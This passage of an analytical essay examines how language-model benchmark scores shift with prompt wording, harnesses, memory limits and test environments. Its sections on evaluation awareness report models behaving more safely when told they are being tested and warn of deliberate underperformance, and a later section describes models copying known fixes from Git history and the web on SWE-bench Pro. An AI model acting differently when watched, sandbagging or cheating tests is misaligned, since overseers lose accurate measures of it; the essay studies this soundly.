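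This is good evidence that the early spreads don't reflect swings in what models can do. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) supports the same conclusion. It scores each option by its most probable paraphrase, which narrows the gaps between a model's English and Spanish results, including in models of up to 120 billion parameters. Log-likelihood scoring evidently rewards familiar phrasing as well as knowledge.

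The objection doesn't explain all of the sensitivity, though. In the multiple-choice tests, Hua and colleagues changed both the marking method and the kind of output being marked. The conventional method only compared probabilities, while the judge marked answers that the model wrote. The improvement therefore can't come entirely from accepting badly formatted answers. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, a correlation of 0.50 still means that the ranking of those four models depended heavily on the template. According to the human markers, Gemma 2 answered 24 of the 50 sampled GPQA questions correctly with some templates and incorrectly with others. Its average score barely changed because the gains and losses cancelled out.

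The objection also doesn't change published scores. If a leaderboard uses a rigid marking program, its scores do depend on wording, and the remedy is to fix the program.

### Newer models

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and six open-weight models on altered versions of existing benchmark questions. The researchers checked that the correct answers stayed the same. Human experts and a language model reviewed a sample of the alterations and judged that 99.8% kept all the crucial information.

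The next table shows the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, from the original text to the worst alteration of each kind, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

| Model | Typos, spacing and other word-level changes | Extra characters around the prompt | Added personas, emotional phrases or explanations | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
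| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Paraphrasing now lowers most of these models' scores by less than a point. GPT-5 is the exception, perhaps because the researchers ran it with minimal reasoning. Typos and similar damage still lower every model's score by at least 6 points. Padding with quotation marks, spaces or line breaks greatly lowers the small Llama model's score but hardly affects GPT-5's.

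Comparing these figures with the spreads from 2023 and 2024 cannot show whether paraphrase sensitivity has fallen sharply, because the studies' designs differ too much. Mizrahi and colleagues rewrote the task instructions, whereas Romanou and colleagues paraphrased the questions. The latter used GPT-4o to write the paraphrases and suggest that it may have made the questions easier by standardising their language. They also asked the models to reply with a letter, so answers in an unexpected form may account for part of the drops.

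A single alteration changed the order of the six open models in 63% of cases. That figure makes the effect look larger than it is, because a swap between two neighbours counts as a change and the study ran each test only once. The rank correlations, which are more informative, were about 0.9 when the researchers put spaces around punctuation or split words, but 0.63 to 0.67 when they padded the prompt with quotation marks or line breaks.

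Romanou and colleagues also report that alterations account for about half the variance in most of the open models' results and more than a quarter in the commercial models'. This is the variance in individual right and wrong answers. If a model answers a question correctly in 8 of 10 versions, the variance within that question is $0.8\times0.2=0.16$; if it succeeds or fails in all 10, the variance is zero. A large share means many answers flip, but the overall score can stay steady if they flip in both directions. With one run per version, some flips may also be due to chance, so the researchers treat their figures as upper bounds.

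In these tests, more reasoning helped little or not at all. When Claude Opus 4.5 worked through each problem in writing before answering, the accuracy lost to typos, missing minor words and extra spaces fell only from 2.8 to 2.4 points. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026) tested three open models from this year, Qwen3.8 27B, DeepSeek V4 Flash and GLM 5.3 Flash, on scoring texts with 16 rating scales. At the highest reasoning level, the share of texts that changed category when the scale's format or sign changed fell by 1.1 and 2.6 points respectively. When the scale's range changed, the share did not fall on average, and for Qwen it rose from 19% to 22%.

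In *ReasonIF* (2025), by contrast, a more explicit prompt did not significantly change how well three reasoning models followed instructions while reasoning. The paper concludes that such models are largely insensitive to wording, but two prompts are limited evidence for such a broad claim.

Rewording a question without changing its meaning no longer seems to affect strong models much, at least when the answer is short and checkable. Messy text still lowers their scores, and since ordinary users make typing mistakes, a benchmark with clean text probably overstates how well these models do in everyday use.

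### Role, stakes, purpose and marking criteria

Evaluators can also tell the model that it is an expert, that the result matters, who will use the work, or how it will be graded. These additions don't change the question or its correct answer, but they give the model new information, so a change in score would be less surprising than one caused by a stray quotation mark.

The most careful test of role framing found almost no effect on scores. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) gave eight reasoning models 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test with three different prompts. The first asked for the answer. The second told the model that it was an instructor with a perfect score on the test and prescribed a procedure for eliminating wrong options. The third asked for only a single letter. GPT-5 scored 98.8%, 98.6% and 98.6%, and Claude Opus 4 scored 97.9%, 98.0%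 and 97.8%.

A study can fail to find a significant difference just because it is too small. Ku therefore added equivalence tests, which check whether the data rule out a difference of more than 2 points in either direction. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 passed all nine of their comparisons. Two small models passed none, even though their scores moved by less than 2 points, because they scored around 60%, where results are noisier.

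A model that scores 98.8% has almost no room to improve, so the expert role could hardly have helped it. QwQ-32B had more room, but its scores barely differed, at 93.2%, 93.3% and 93.2%. However, every model in the study dates from 2025 or earlier, and a role has little chance to affect answers on a multiple-choice exam. An instruction to act as a cautious engineer might well change how an agent carries out a repair.

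Ku's results also show that a small study can mislead. On a single 77-question exam, one of the small models scored 53%, 60% and 70% with the three prompts, and the difference was statistically significant. On the larger set, the same model scored 63%, 62% and 63%.

Tone has no consistent effect either. In *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) found that politeness and restrictions on the form of the answer each raised performance in some cases and lowered it in others. A benefit from "please" on one set of questions is therefore not a good reason to expect one on another.

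Evidence on the effect of telling a model about the stakes is weaker. Romanou and colleagues included emotional phrases among their alterations but grouped them with personas and extra explanations. The most harmful alteration in that group lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by 1.6 points and GPT-5's by 4.8, so emotional phrases did no more harm than that on average. These results don't show whether a plain statement that the result matters would help.

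In one small test, stating the purpose of a task did not improve the performance of recent models. *More Reader Data or a Better Teacher?* (2026) asked seven models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, to rank the sentences on a page by importance, and compared the rankings with the passages that readers had highlighted. A prompt aimed at those readers did not bring the rankings closer to the highlights. The researchers added this check late and describe it as exploratory.

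*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) counts errors in the step-by-step reasoning of models that handle images and text, and it found that telling a model what the marker will penalise has a modest effect. When the prompt warned against the specific kinds of error that the researchers were counting, such as unsupported claims and contradictions of earlier steps, the error rate fell by 4 points, and roughly one chain of reasoning in five still contained an error. The study separately varied the prompt for the language model that did the marking, a change that can affect the marks but not the reasoning.

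A single wording is a poor basis for estimating the effect of a type of framing, because the effect can vary widely with phrasing. *AfriSyCo* (2026) studied how often models adopt an answer that the prompt asserts, which tests deference more than capability. The assertion shifted the models' choices by 42 points in one family of prompts, 28 in another and 20 in a third. With a set of paraphrases in Twi, a Ghanaian language, the rate at which the small model Qwen3-8B chose the asserted answer fell from 71% to 4%.

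### Whether models can recognise a test

Test questions are often recognizable as tests, and a model may respond differently when a prompt resembles one. *Evaluation awareness* is the usual name for a model's ability to tell tests from real use, although the measurements don't require awareness in the human sense.

A common method is to show a model a transcript and ask whether it came from a test. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) report in *EvalDetectBench* that Needham and colleagues introduced the first dedicated benchmark of this kind in 2025, with 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. The results are in AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen test transcript gets a higher "this is a test" rating than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The best of nine leading models reached 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work.

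Li and colleagues updated the method with 746 newer transcripts and 12 models. Each model answered up to five yes-or-no questions about each transcript, and its rating was the share of its answers that indicated a test. AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6, and within each commercial family the newest model did best.

The measurement of test recognition was sensitive to its set-up. Questions that worked well for one model worked badly for others, and using the same questions for all models understated AUROC by up to 0.08. Li and colleagues therefore used a fifth of the transcripts to choose questions for each model separately. They also had each of six models judge real-use transcripts generated by all six. Every judge rated the transcripts from Claude Opus 4.5 as the least test-like, and which model wrote a transcript explained 11% of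 the variation in ratings. Test recognition would therefore look easier on a benchmark with many Claude transcripts among its real-use examples than on one with few.

Models may also be detecting a benchmark's format rather than its purpose. Tests tend to contain neat questions with lettered options, whereas real users write casually. Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, examined this in 37 open models. On ordinary transcripts, 24 models beat chance at recognising tests, with a best AUROC of 0.71. They then used a set of prompts that crossed format with context, so that some real requests looked like benchmark items and some test items looked like chat. The best AUROC fell to 0.62, and two models that had seemed able to recognise tests dropped to about 0.5, which is chance, and called almost anything in benchmark format a test.

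Researchers with access to a model's internals can train a linear probe, a simple classifier that detects a pattern in the model's internal activity. Chaudhary, Su and colleagues used probes on 15 models in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* and found that recognition of evaluations grew steadily with model size. For this comparison, Nayan and colleagues used the models' answers instead and found only a weak relation with size and a stronger one with instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. Both results may be right, because a probe can detect information that never affects a model's answers.

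Probes have the same difficulty with format. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* reports that probes respond overwhelmingly to the structured layout of benchmarks and fail on free-form prompts. However, *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that, in six open-weight models, a probe trained on simple contrasting pairs also worked on new benchmarks. That would be strong evidence that the probe detects more than format only if those benchmarks did not share the layout of the training pairs.

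None of this establishes that a model recognises a test while taking it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out that a model may say "yes, this is a test" when asked without having recognised it as one while answering the original prompt. Researchers can search the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, but Li and colleagues regard these as a lower limit on how often models recognise tests, since a model may do so without writing about it.

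### Whether recognition changes the score

Most experiments on how recognizing a test affects models concern safety, where the score depends on a model's behavior rather than its ability. In *Evaluation Faking*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models harmful requests and measured how often they responded safely. When the system prompt announced a formal evaluation and described its theme, metrics and consequences, DeepSeek-V3's safety rate rose from 55% to 100% and Mistral Large's from 3% to 78%. DeepSeek-R1 referred to being evaluated in 80% of its reasoning traces, but its safety rate rose only from 1% to 34%. The smallest models' rates barely changed.

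The announcement told the models both that they were being evaluated and what the evaluation was about, so it can't isolate the effect of recognizing an evaluation. Nayan and colleagues' results raise a similar doubt. Across 35 models, telling the model that a grader would assess its response lowered compliance with harmful requests from 18.0% to 13.2%, and telling it that the situation was real lowered compliance to 12.2%. Since these nearly opposite messages had similar effects, the models may simply become more careful when a prompt adds any serious remark. Marking by a language-model judge showed 21 significant framing effects among 140 combinations of model and message, while marking by a keyword rule showed one. The cruder marking therefore hid an effect of wording, the reverse of what Hua and colleagues found.

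In *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) edited the model's weights instead of changing the prompt. They found internal activity that accompanied reasoning about tests, then strengthened or weakened it. Before the edit, 18% of QwQ-32B's responses to one set of prompts showed signs of test recognition. Strengthening the activity raised this to 58%, and weakening it reduced it to below 1%. Behaviour on harmful tasks also changed, but the direction depended on the model and the task. Editing weights can alter more than the intended trait, so this method has its own confounds.

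None of these results can be applied to capability scores. Changing the prompt can immediately make a model refuse more requests, but being tested can't make it solve a problem beyond its ability. Fan and colleagues conclude that in mathematics or programming, recognizing a test may lower a model's score but will rarely raise it above its normal level.

That conclusion is plausible if the amount of reasoning is fixed, but a model could also reason for longer when a prompt looks like an exam. In Ku's study, switching off the reasoning phase lowered accuracy by up to 8 points. If a model reasoned less in casual use than in tests, its score would overstate its performance in casual use, even though the test measured a real ability.

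There is little evidence about this. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which adding or removing remarks about being tested had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models. Nayan and colleagues told 35 models that they were being tested, then scored how well they could distinguish test prompts from real ones. The score fell for 21 models and rose for 14, with changes in AUROC from −0.10 to +0.08. The task has right answers, but the added message bears directly on them, so the result is weak evidence about how such a message would affect scores in mathematics or coding. Li and colleagues warn that models may deliberately underperform or use their knowledge of a test to cheat.

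A cleaner experiment would use tasks with checkable answers, vary how much the surroundings look like a test without adding information about the task, and compare success rates. It would also record how much the model reasoned in each case.

### Choosing among wordings

When researchers vary a prompt, they control which text the model reads, so a repeatable difference in results is an effect of the whole change in the text. Ku's expert prompt combined a role with a procedure, and if it had raised scores, nobody could have told which part was responsible. Separating their effects would take a crossed design that tests the role alone, the procedure alone, both together, and neither.

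*MuSeToM* (2026), which tests whether models can tell when a sensory cue in a story should change a belief, used such a design on a small scale. It crossed two wordings with two sets of answers, one of which let the model say it was uncertain. With the original wording, offering this option lowered the share of "the belief changes" answers from 77% to 59% for cues that should change the belief, and from 42% to 35% for misleading cues that should not. Even with neutral wording and the extra option, the models still predicted a change 19 points more often for misleading cues than for plainly irrelevant ones. The sample had only 90 items and four models, but all four showed the gap.

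An evaluator cannot determine from accuracy figures alone whether the version with the uncertain option is the right one. The same problem arises with the login repair described at the start. The agent will probably produce more successful repairs if the task text mentions both empty and missing passwords than if it mentions only empty ones. An evaluator should use the fuller text to test whether the agent can write the repair, but not to test whether it notices missing passwords unprompted, because the fuller text already mentions them.

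The choice also affects how to combine results over many wordings. Mizrahi and colleagues recommend the average score for someone who needs a model to handle varied instructions, and the best wording's score for someone building a product around one carefully chosen prompt. Searching for that prompt is a form of elicitation. On their simple language tasks, models based on Llama matched those based on Google's T5 when each used its best wording, but had lower average scores because they did badly with many of the paraphrases.

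## Experiments that change the harness or the computer

When a model only answers questions, the prompt is almost the entire set-up. With an agent, researchers can also change the harness or the computer while keeping the model and tasks fixed. The results of these experiments are noisier than those of studies that vary the prompt's wording.

### How much scores vary when nothing changes

Bjarnason and colleagues measured this noise on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which an agent must fix a reported bug in a real software project and automated tests check the fix. They ran all twelve combinations of three open-weight models, two harnesses and two temperature settings ten times each, for a total of 60,000 attempts.

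Within a combination, the best and worst of the ten scores were 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points apart. Two runs usually differ by less than that, so the standard deviation, which was mostly between 1 and 2 points, is a better guide to chance variation. If it is 1.5 points, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of $1.5\sqrt{2}$, or about 2.1 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation only for gaps of more than about 4 points.

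The scores vary less because some tasks are much easier than others. The model DeepSWE-preview averaged 31.4% with one of the harnesses, and its scores had a standard deviation of 1.0 point. If the tasks had been equally hard, the standard deviation would have been 2.1 points.

Two runs on the same task often diverge within the first few percent of their tokens. An agent that opens a different file early forms a different idea of the bug and may write a different fix.

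The same runs also compare two harnesses, although the team designed them to study noise. Nano-agent is a minimal program that the team wrote, and R2E-Gym has more features. The table gives average scores at temperature zero.

| Model | nano-agent | R2E-Gym | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 16.4% | 22.3% | +5.9 points |
| DeepSWE-preview | 20.4% | 19.2% | −1.2 points |
| Devstral-2 | 63.8% | 35.4% | −28.4 points |

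Devstral-2 loses almost half its score with the harness that helps Qwen3-32B. Changing the harness also reverses the ranking of DeepSWE-preview and Qwen3-32B. Each average comes from ten runs, so chance is unlikely to explain the reversal on these 500 tasks. Unfamiliarity can't explain why DeepSWE-preview falls behind with R2E-Gym, because the model's developers used that harness to train it.

With R2E-Gym at the temperature settings that the models' developers recommend, DeepSWE-preview beats Qwen3-32B by 34.4% to 23.9%. At temperature zero, which of the two models leads depends on the harness. But the lead also changes if the harness stays R2E-Gym and the temperature goes from zero to the recommended settings.

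### What the ARC-AGI-3 harnesses keep in memory

ARC-AGI-3 consists of turn-based games without instructions. A player has to discover what the controls do, work out the goal and complete each level. The score compares the player's number of actions with the median among people who completed the level. Forgetting what earlier moves revealed lowers the score because the player needs extra actions to rediscover it.

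Suppose that on its twelfth move a model works out that a yellow tile turns a bridge, and plans the next five moves. The Standard harness discards the model's private reasoning after each move, so the model keeps the discovery only if it wrote it in its notes. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that in July the official harness showed the model its past moves and brief notes, but dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters.

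The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next, so the model still has the plan it made on the previous move. ARC Prize can't read the preserved reasoning. When the conversation grows too long, the harness replaces older material with a summary, a process called *compaction*.

ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra with both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, on a set of games that it keeps partly private.

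| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 points |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 points |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 points |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 points |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 points |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 points |

The harnesses differ by at least 35.9 points, far more than the noise in the coding runs. Astra scores 34 points higher with the Adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness at maximum effort.

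Measured in percentage points, the effect of effort depends strongly on the harness. Between low and maximum effort, scores span 45 points with the Standard harness but only 3.2 points with the Adapter. Someone who tested effort with only one harness would therefore conclude that it matters a great deal or hardly at all, depending on which harness they used.

Part of this interaction is a ceiling effect. Astra already scores 98.0% with the Adapter at low effort, so more reasoning can add at most 2 percentage points. At maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels and averaged 51.7% fewer actions per level, but scored 98.6%. The score has little room to reflect improvements beyond human efficiency. Effort may still affect how well Astra plays with the Adapter, and a harder set of games might show that effect.

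The interaction looks much smaller when measured by the share of the shortfall from 100% that the Adapter removes, which is between 95% and nearly 100% at all six effort levels. The Adapter reduces the shortfall from 82.5 points to 2.0 at low effort, and from 37.3 to 1.4 at maximum effort. The small differences among the Adapter scores aren't enough to rank the effort levels, because each score is a single figure with no estimate of run-to-run variation. The same caution applies to the odd result that, on the Standard harness, Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning effort as with low effort.

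The Adapter's runs cost between about $17,000 and $23,000 each, against $26,000 to $50,000 for the Standard harness, so extra spending can't explain the Adapter's advantage. When both harnesses solved the same game at the same effort level, the Adapter used 49% fewer tokens and was 3.66 times as fast.

OpenAI had already tried a similar change in July on an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness. OpenAI then rebuilt the harness to retain Sol's reasoning and use compaction, and Sol scored 38.3% with about a sixth of the output tokens. In the official runs, OpenAI found that Sol spent a long time on each action because it had to interpret the game again each time. With the new harness, Sol spent less time on each action and followed more coherent strategies.

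OpenAI published no score with only one of the two settings changed, so nobody can divide the 25 points between them.

### The dispute over the right conditions

ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies. The harness gives every model the same simple interface and all the information needed to solve each game, and lets the model decide what to write down. ARC Prize believes a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under these conditions. On this view, note-taking is part of the ability being tested. Astra took unusually good notes, recording objects, rules and plans in a compact notation of its own.

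OpenAI argues that benchmarks should match actual use. It trains its models to reason privately and to keep that reasoning throughout a conversation, and they run that way in ChatGPT and in OpenAI's coding product, Codex. A test that deletes the reasoning after every move puts the model in a situation that it wasn't trained for and that customers of those products don't encounter.

OpenAI has an interest in this argument because the settings raise its scores and are features of a programming interface it sells. Its article ends by recommending the settings to customers and to anyone who compares models. But ARC Prize ran Astra itself and found an even larger gap, so readers no longer have to take OpenAI's word for the size of the effect.

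OpenAI's claim about actual use is reasonable for its own products. The Adapter is also more natural for comparing models with people, since a person playing one of the games remembers why they made their last move. The choice is less clear for comparing companies, because a shared interface may favour a model that writes thorough notes over one that depends on retained reasoning. But if each company supplies its own memory features, the test compares their software as well as their models. ARC Prize now intends to publish both results with clear labels, which suits both purposes.

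Scores should be labelled with their harness because people have already mixed up results from different ones. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many outlets, including TNW itself, compared Astra's 99.9% with the Adapter to GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% with the Standard harness. With the Standard harness, Astra's score is 62.7%, still far above Sol's. TNW also says that OpenAI's draft announcement gave Astra's score as 98.6%, which matches the maximum-effort result, but the published version gave 99.99%.

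Other harnesses go further than the Adapter. In one called PRO-LONG, Astra could write and run programs, and it built maze solvers and route planners for individual games. ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, and notes that the people in its human tests had no such tools. A better harness can also help models from companies other than OpenAI. According to TNW, Claude Opus 5 had scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 before it cleared every level with a harness that Nvidia built. The two results are not directly comparable, because the score also depends on how many actions the model takes.

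### When the harness does the task

A harness can also help so much that the score no longer reflects the model. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, found this in their own benchmark, ComtradeBench. The agent has to collect trade records from a data service that sometimes fails, repeats records and mixes in summary rows that don't belong.

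The original harness retried failed requests, removed duplicates, deleted summary rows, fetched every page and submitted the result, so the model had almost nothing left to decide. On the published leaderboard, the models Kimi and Claude each averaged 97.5 points, and a simple script with no language model averaged 96.8.

The researchers then replaced this harness with one that left all the work to the model. They ran seven models on one task, with five versions of the data for each harness, and compared every submission with the correct records. With the original harness, all seven models submitted identical files and scored a perfect 1. With the new harness, four still scored 1, GPT-4o averaged 0.4, and GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.

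The two lowest-scoring models may still be able to handle duplicates. Llama retrieved about 83% of the records in a version where the harness did part of the work, but its submissions were empty when it had to write out and submit the records itself. Removing the harness's help made the model's own choices visible, but it also added a clerical task that some models could not do.

The team's other harness experiment used tau-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks in which one model plays the customer and another has to help. Three models attempted 15 tasks with each of the four harnesses that come with the benchmark. Under the "act" harness, the model gives only its next action, while under "react" it writes out some reasoning before each action. Changing the harness moved one model's score by up to 0.267 on a 0-to-1 scale. GPT-4o tied with Claude Sonnet 4.6 under "act" but came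 last of the three under "react".

The change in ranking may be real, but the experiment is too small to establish it. With 15 tasks, a change of 0.267 is four tasks. Each model attempted each task once per harness, no significance test showed a clear difference, and the researchers say the noise was about as large as the spread. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the three models tested, also played the customer in every conversation.

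### Tracing a gap on SWE-bench Pro

SWE-bench Pro is a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, with 731 public tasks in several programming languages. Claude Opus 4.5 supposedly scores 45.9% on it with a standard harness and 55.4% with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang and colleagues cite these scores as evidence that the harness alone can change a score by 9.5 points.

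The lower figure has a clear origin. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* leaderboard, which the benchmark's creator maintains, lists Claude Opus 4.5 at 45.89%, give or take 3.60 points. That margin is what one would expect from having only 731 tasks:

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.459\times0.541}{731}}\approx0.036.$$

The margin therefore reflects the choice of tasks, not a measurement of how much repeated runs differ.

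For the higher figure, Zhang and colleagues cite a leaderboard page from Morph, a company that sells a search tool for coding agents. A chart by Quesma (2026) lists the same 55.4% among the self-reported scores and gives no details of the run. The two numbers therefore come from different evaluators, and the chart doesn't show whether the harness was the only difference between the runs.

Other results cast doubt on the 9.5-point gap. *Auggie tops SWE-Bench Pro* (Joobandi, 2026) reports that Augment Code, which sells the coding agent Auggie, ran Claude Opus 4.5 on all 731 tasks with three commercial harnesses. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit, tested the same model with Terminus-2, a simple harness that gives the agent only a command line, and published the result in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*.

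| Harness for Claude Opus 4.5 | Score | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | 45.9% | Scale Labs |
| Claude Code | 49.8% | Joobandi |
| Cursor | 50.2% | Joobandi |
| Terminus-2 | 51.4% | CAIS |
| Auggie | 51.8% | Joobandi |
| Claude Code | 55.4% | Self-reported, in the chart by Quesma |

The two Claude Code scores differ by 5.6 points, more than the 3.9 points between SWE-agent and the lower of the two. Much of the apparent harness effect may therefore come from other differences between the evaluators. CAIS quotes Anthropic's reported score for the model, which is 51.6%.

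Augment Code's comparison is cleaner because one company ran all three harnesses, but the company had a product to promote and the results span only 2.1 points. Joobandi attributes Auggie's lead to its system for finding relevant code in a large project. Without repeated runs, a lead that small could also be due to chance.

CAIS provides better evidence of a harness effect on this benchmark. It tested three versions of GPT-5.4 with both Terminus-2 and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex CLI. The full model's score rose from 50.5% with Terminus-2 to 54.7% with Codex CLI, the mini version's from 38.3% to 50.7%, and that of the smallest, nano, from 37.4% to 52.1%. The gap between the full model and nano shrank from 13.1 points to 2.6. A buyer who saw only the Terminus-2 results would greatly overestimate how much performance they would lose by choosing nano in Codex CLI.

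Even with OpenAI's harness, CAIS did not match all of OpenAI's published figures. The full model scored 3.0 points lower and the mini version 3.7 points lower, although nano was within half a point. Naming the harness evidently doesn't specify the whole set-up. CAIS had also blocked some ways of finding the answers, which may account for part of the difference.

Test conditions can also differ within a single organisation's leaderboard. On the Scale Labs board, only the five highest entries used a harness called mini-swe-agent. Some entries had a limit of 50 turns and a cap on cost, while the rest had 250 turns and no cap. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 6 points higher than Claude Opus 4.5, but it also used the newer harness.

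### Memory and processing power

A test can change even when the model, task text and harness stay the same. Anthropic discovered this when its scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 did not match the official leaderboard. As many as 6% of the tasks were failing because of container errors, mostly unrelated to the quality of the agent's work. Anthropic's system stopped any container that exceeded its allocated resources, while the leaderboard's host let containers briefly exceed theirs.

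Anthropic then ran the benchmark at six resource levels, from strict enforcement of the recommended amounts (1x) to no limit. The container error rate fell from 5.8% at 1x to 2.1% at 3x and 0.5% with no limit. The success rate rose by 6 percentage points between 1x and no limit, a difference that chance alone would produce less than 1% of the time.

Up to 3x, the extra resources made the test more stable without clearly raising the score. The change in success rate was within the noise, with a p-value of 0.40. If the resources had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least that large about 40% of the time. Anthropic looked at the tasks that had crashed at 1x and found that most of the agents were not heading for a correct solution anyway, so preventing those crashes mostly turned container errors into ordinary failures.

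Beyond 3x, container errors fell by another 1.6 points while successes rose by almost 4 points. Even if every prevented error had become a success, more than 2 points of the gain would still have come from attempts that had not ended in a recorded container error. With more resources, agents could install large software packages, start demanding programs and run test suites that need a lot of memory.

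In one task, the agent must fit a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how several variables depend on one another. Some models begin by installing a large collection of standard data-science software. This works when the memory limit is generous, but when it is tight, the container runs out of memory during the installation, before the agent has written any of the solution. Other models write the mathematics themselves with basic tools and need far less memory. The memory limit therefore partly determines which models' approaches succeed.

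The 3x figure is only a rough boundary. The change below it was not statistically significant and the change above it was larger, but a small benefit below 3x could have gone undetected. The boundary would also be different on a benchmark with different tasks. Anthropic's explanation is still persuasive because it fits both the error rates and the kinds of task that improved.

The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where the tasks need fewer resources. Anthropic ran 227 problems ten times each at several memory levels, and scores were 1.54 points higher with five times the baseline memory. If these runs varied as much as those of Bjarnason and colleagues, the difference between two such averages would have a standard deviation of roughly 0.5 to 1.2 points. The result therefore suggests a real effect, and the steady rise in scores from level to level makes the evidence somewhat stronger.

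Anthropic found an effect in the same direction in several Claude models, though its size varied. It also noticed that success rates varied with the time of day, perhaps because its model service responds more slowly when traffic is heavy, but it did not measure this. The company concludes that readers should be sceptical of leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the evaluators document and match their set-ups. The SWE-bench Pro figures suggest that even a 5-point gap can be too small to trust when different organisations ran the tests.

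### Answers in the files and on the network

The test environment can also contain the answer. Benchmarks such as SWE-bench use bugs that programmers have already fixed, and the fixes remain on public websites. A project's files may also include its Git history, a record of every change to the code. If the evaluator builds the container carelessly, that history includes the fix, and an agent can find and copy it.

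Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes an audit by Cursor, a company that sells a coding tool and trains its own model, Composer. Cursor used an AI agent to examine 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at maximum effort on SWE-bench Pro. The agent judged that in 63% of the successful attempts, the model had retrieved the known fix. In 57% of all attempts the model had found the fix on the public web, and in 9% it had searched the Git history.

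Cursor then closed both routes. It replaced the project's history with a single starting entry and restored the original only for scoring. It also blocked network access except to a list of sites that supply software packages. On SWE-bench Pro, Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0% and Composer 2.5's from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6's score changed by less than one percentage point.

On SWE-bench Multilingual, a related benchmark, closing the routes moved Composer 2.5 from ahead of Opus 4.6 (79.2% against 76.3%) to behind it (71.6% against 76.1%). Opus 4.8 lost about 4 points at medium and high reasoning effort and 9 at maximum. One possible reason is that a model that works longer on a task has more opportunity to look for the answer.

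An agent that copies a repair may still be able to write one itself. If 63% of Opus 4.8's successes had depended entirely on retrieval, its score without them would have been about 32%. Its score in the rerun was 73.0%, so in most of those cases the model apparently could repair the fault without looking it up. Counting retrievals would therefore exaggerate the loss of ability, and the rerun gives a better estimate.

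Blocking most of the internet in the rerun also removes documentation and technical discussions, not just the published fixes, so some of the lost points may reflect the loss of legitimate help. Jain acknowledges that the gaps also depend on the prompt, and that telling the model to keep working without stopping increased attempts to find the answer. He adds that the SWE-bench maintainers have since removed the future history from their containers, but Cursor used copies made before that change.

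These figures come from Cursor, a vendor that prefers benchmarks built from private code, including its own CursorBench, and the results support that preference. But Cursor also reported a large drop in its own model's score, which it had little commercial reason to exaggerate. CAIS independently found agents using both routes on SWE-bench Pro and blocked them in a similar way, by hiding the history and cutting off access to GitHub, where most of the projects are stored. It warns that more capable models may find other routes.

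Closing these routes isn't always right, since programmers can search the web at work and a company may want to know how well an agent performs with the same access. But searching helps more on a benchmark of past bugs than it would on new ones, whose fixes nobody has published yet.

### What changing one factor at a time misses

Anthropic's memory test is a typical single-factor experiment. It changes one part of the set-up, so the cause of a difference is clear, but it measures the effect under only one combination of the other settings. Extra memory for a large installation helps an agent only if the time limit lets the installation finish, so the same experiment with a shorter limit might have found no gain.

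Adding up effects measured in separate experiments can give impossible scores. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra scores 35.2% on the Standard harness with no reasoning effort. Switching to the Adapter adds 61.5 points, and raising effort to the maximum on the Standard harness adds 27.5. Adding both gains to the original score gives 124.2%, but the actual score with both changes is 98.6%.

The difference is the interaction. Let $S_{00}$ be the score at the starting point, $S_{10}$ the score after changing only the harness, $S_{01}$ after changing only the effort, and $S_{11}$ after changing both. The interaction is

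$$I=(S_{11}-S_{01})-(S_{10}-S_{00}).$$

Here it is $(98.6-62.7)-(96.7-35.2)$, or −25.6 points. Estimating it takes all four scores, and a single-factor experiment never produces $S_{11}$.

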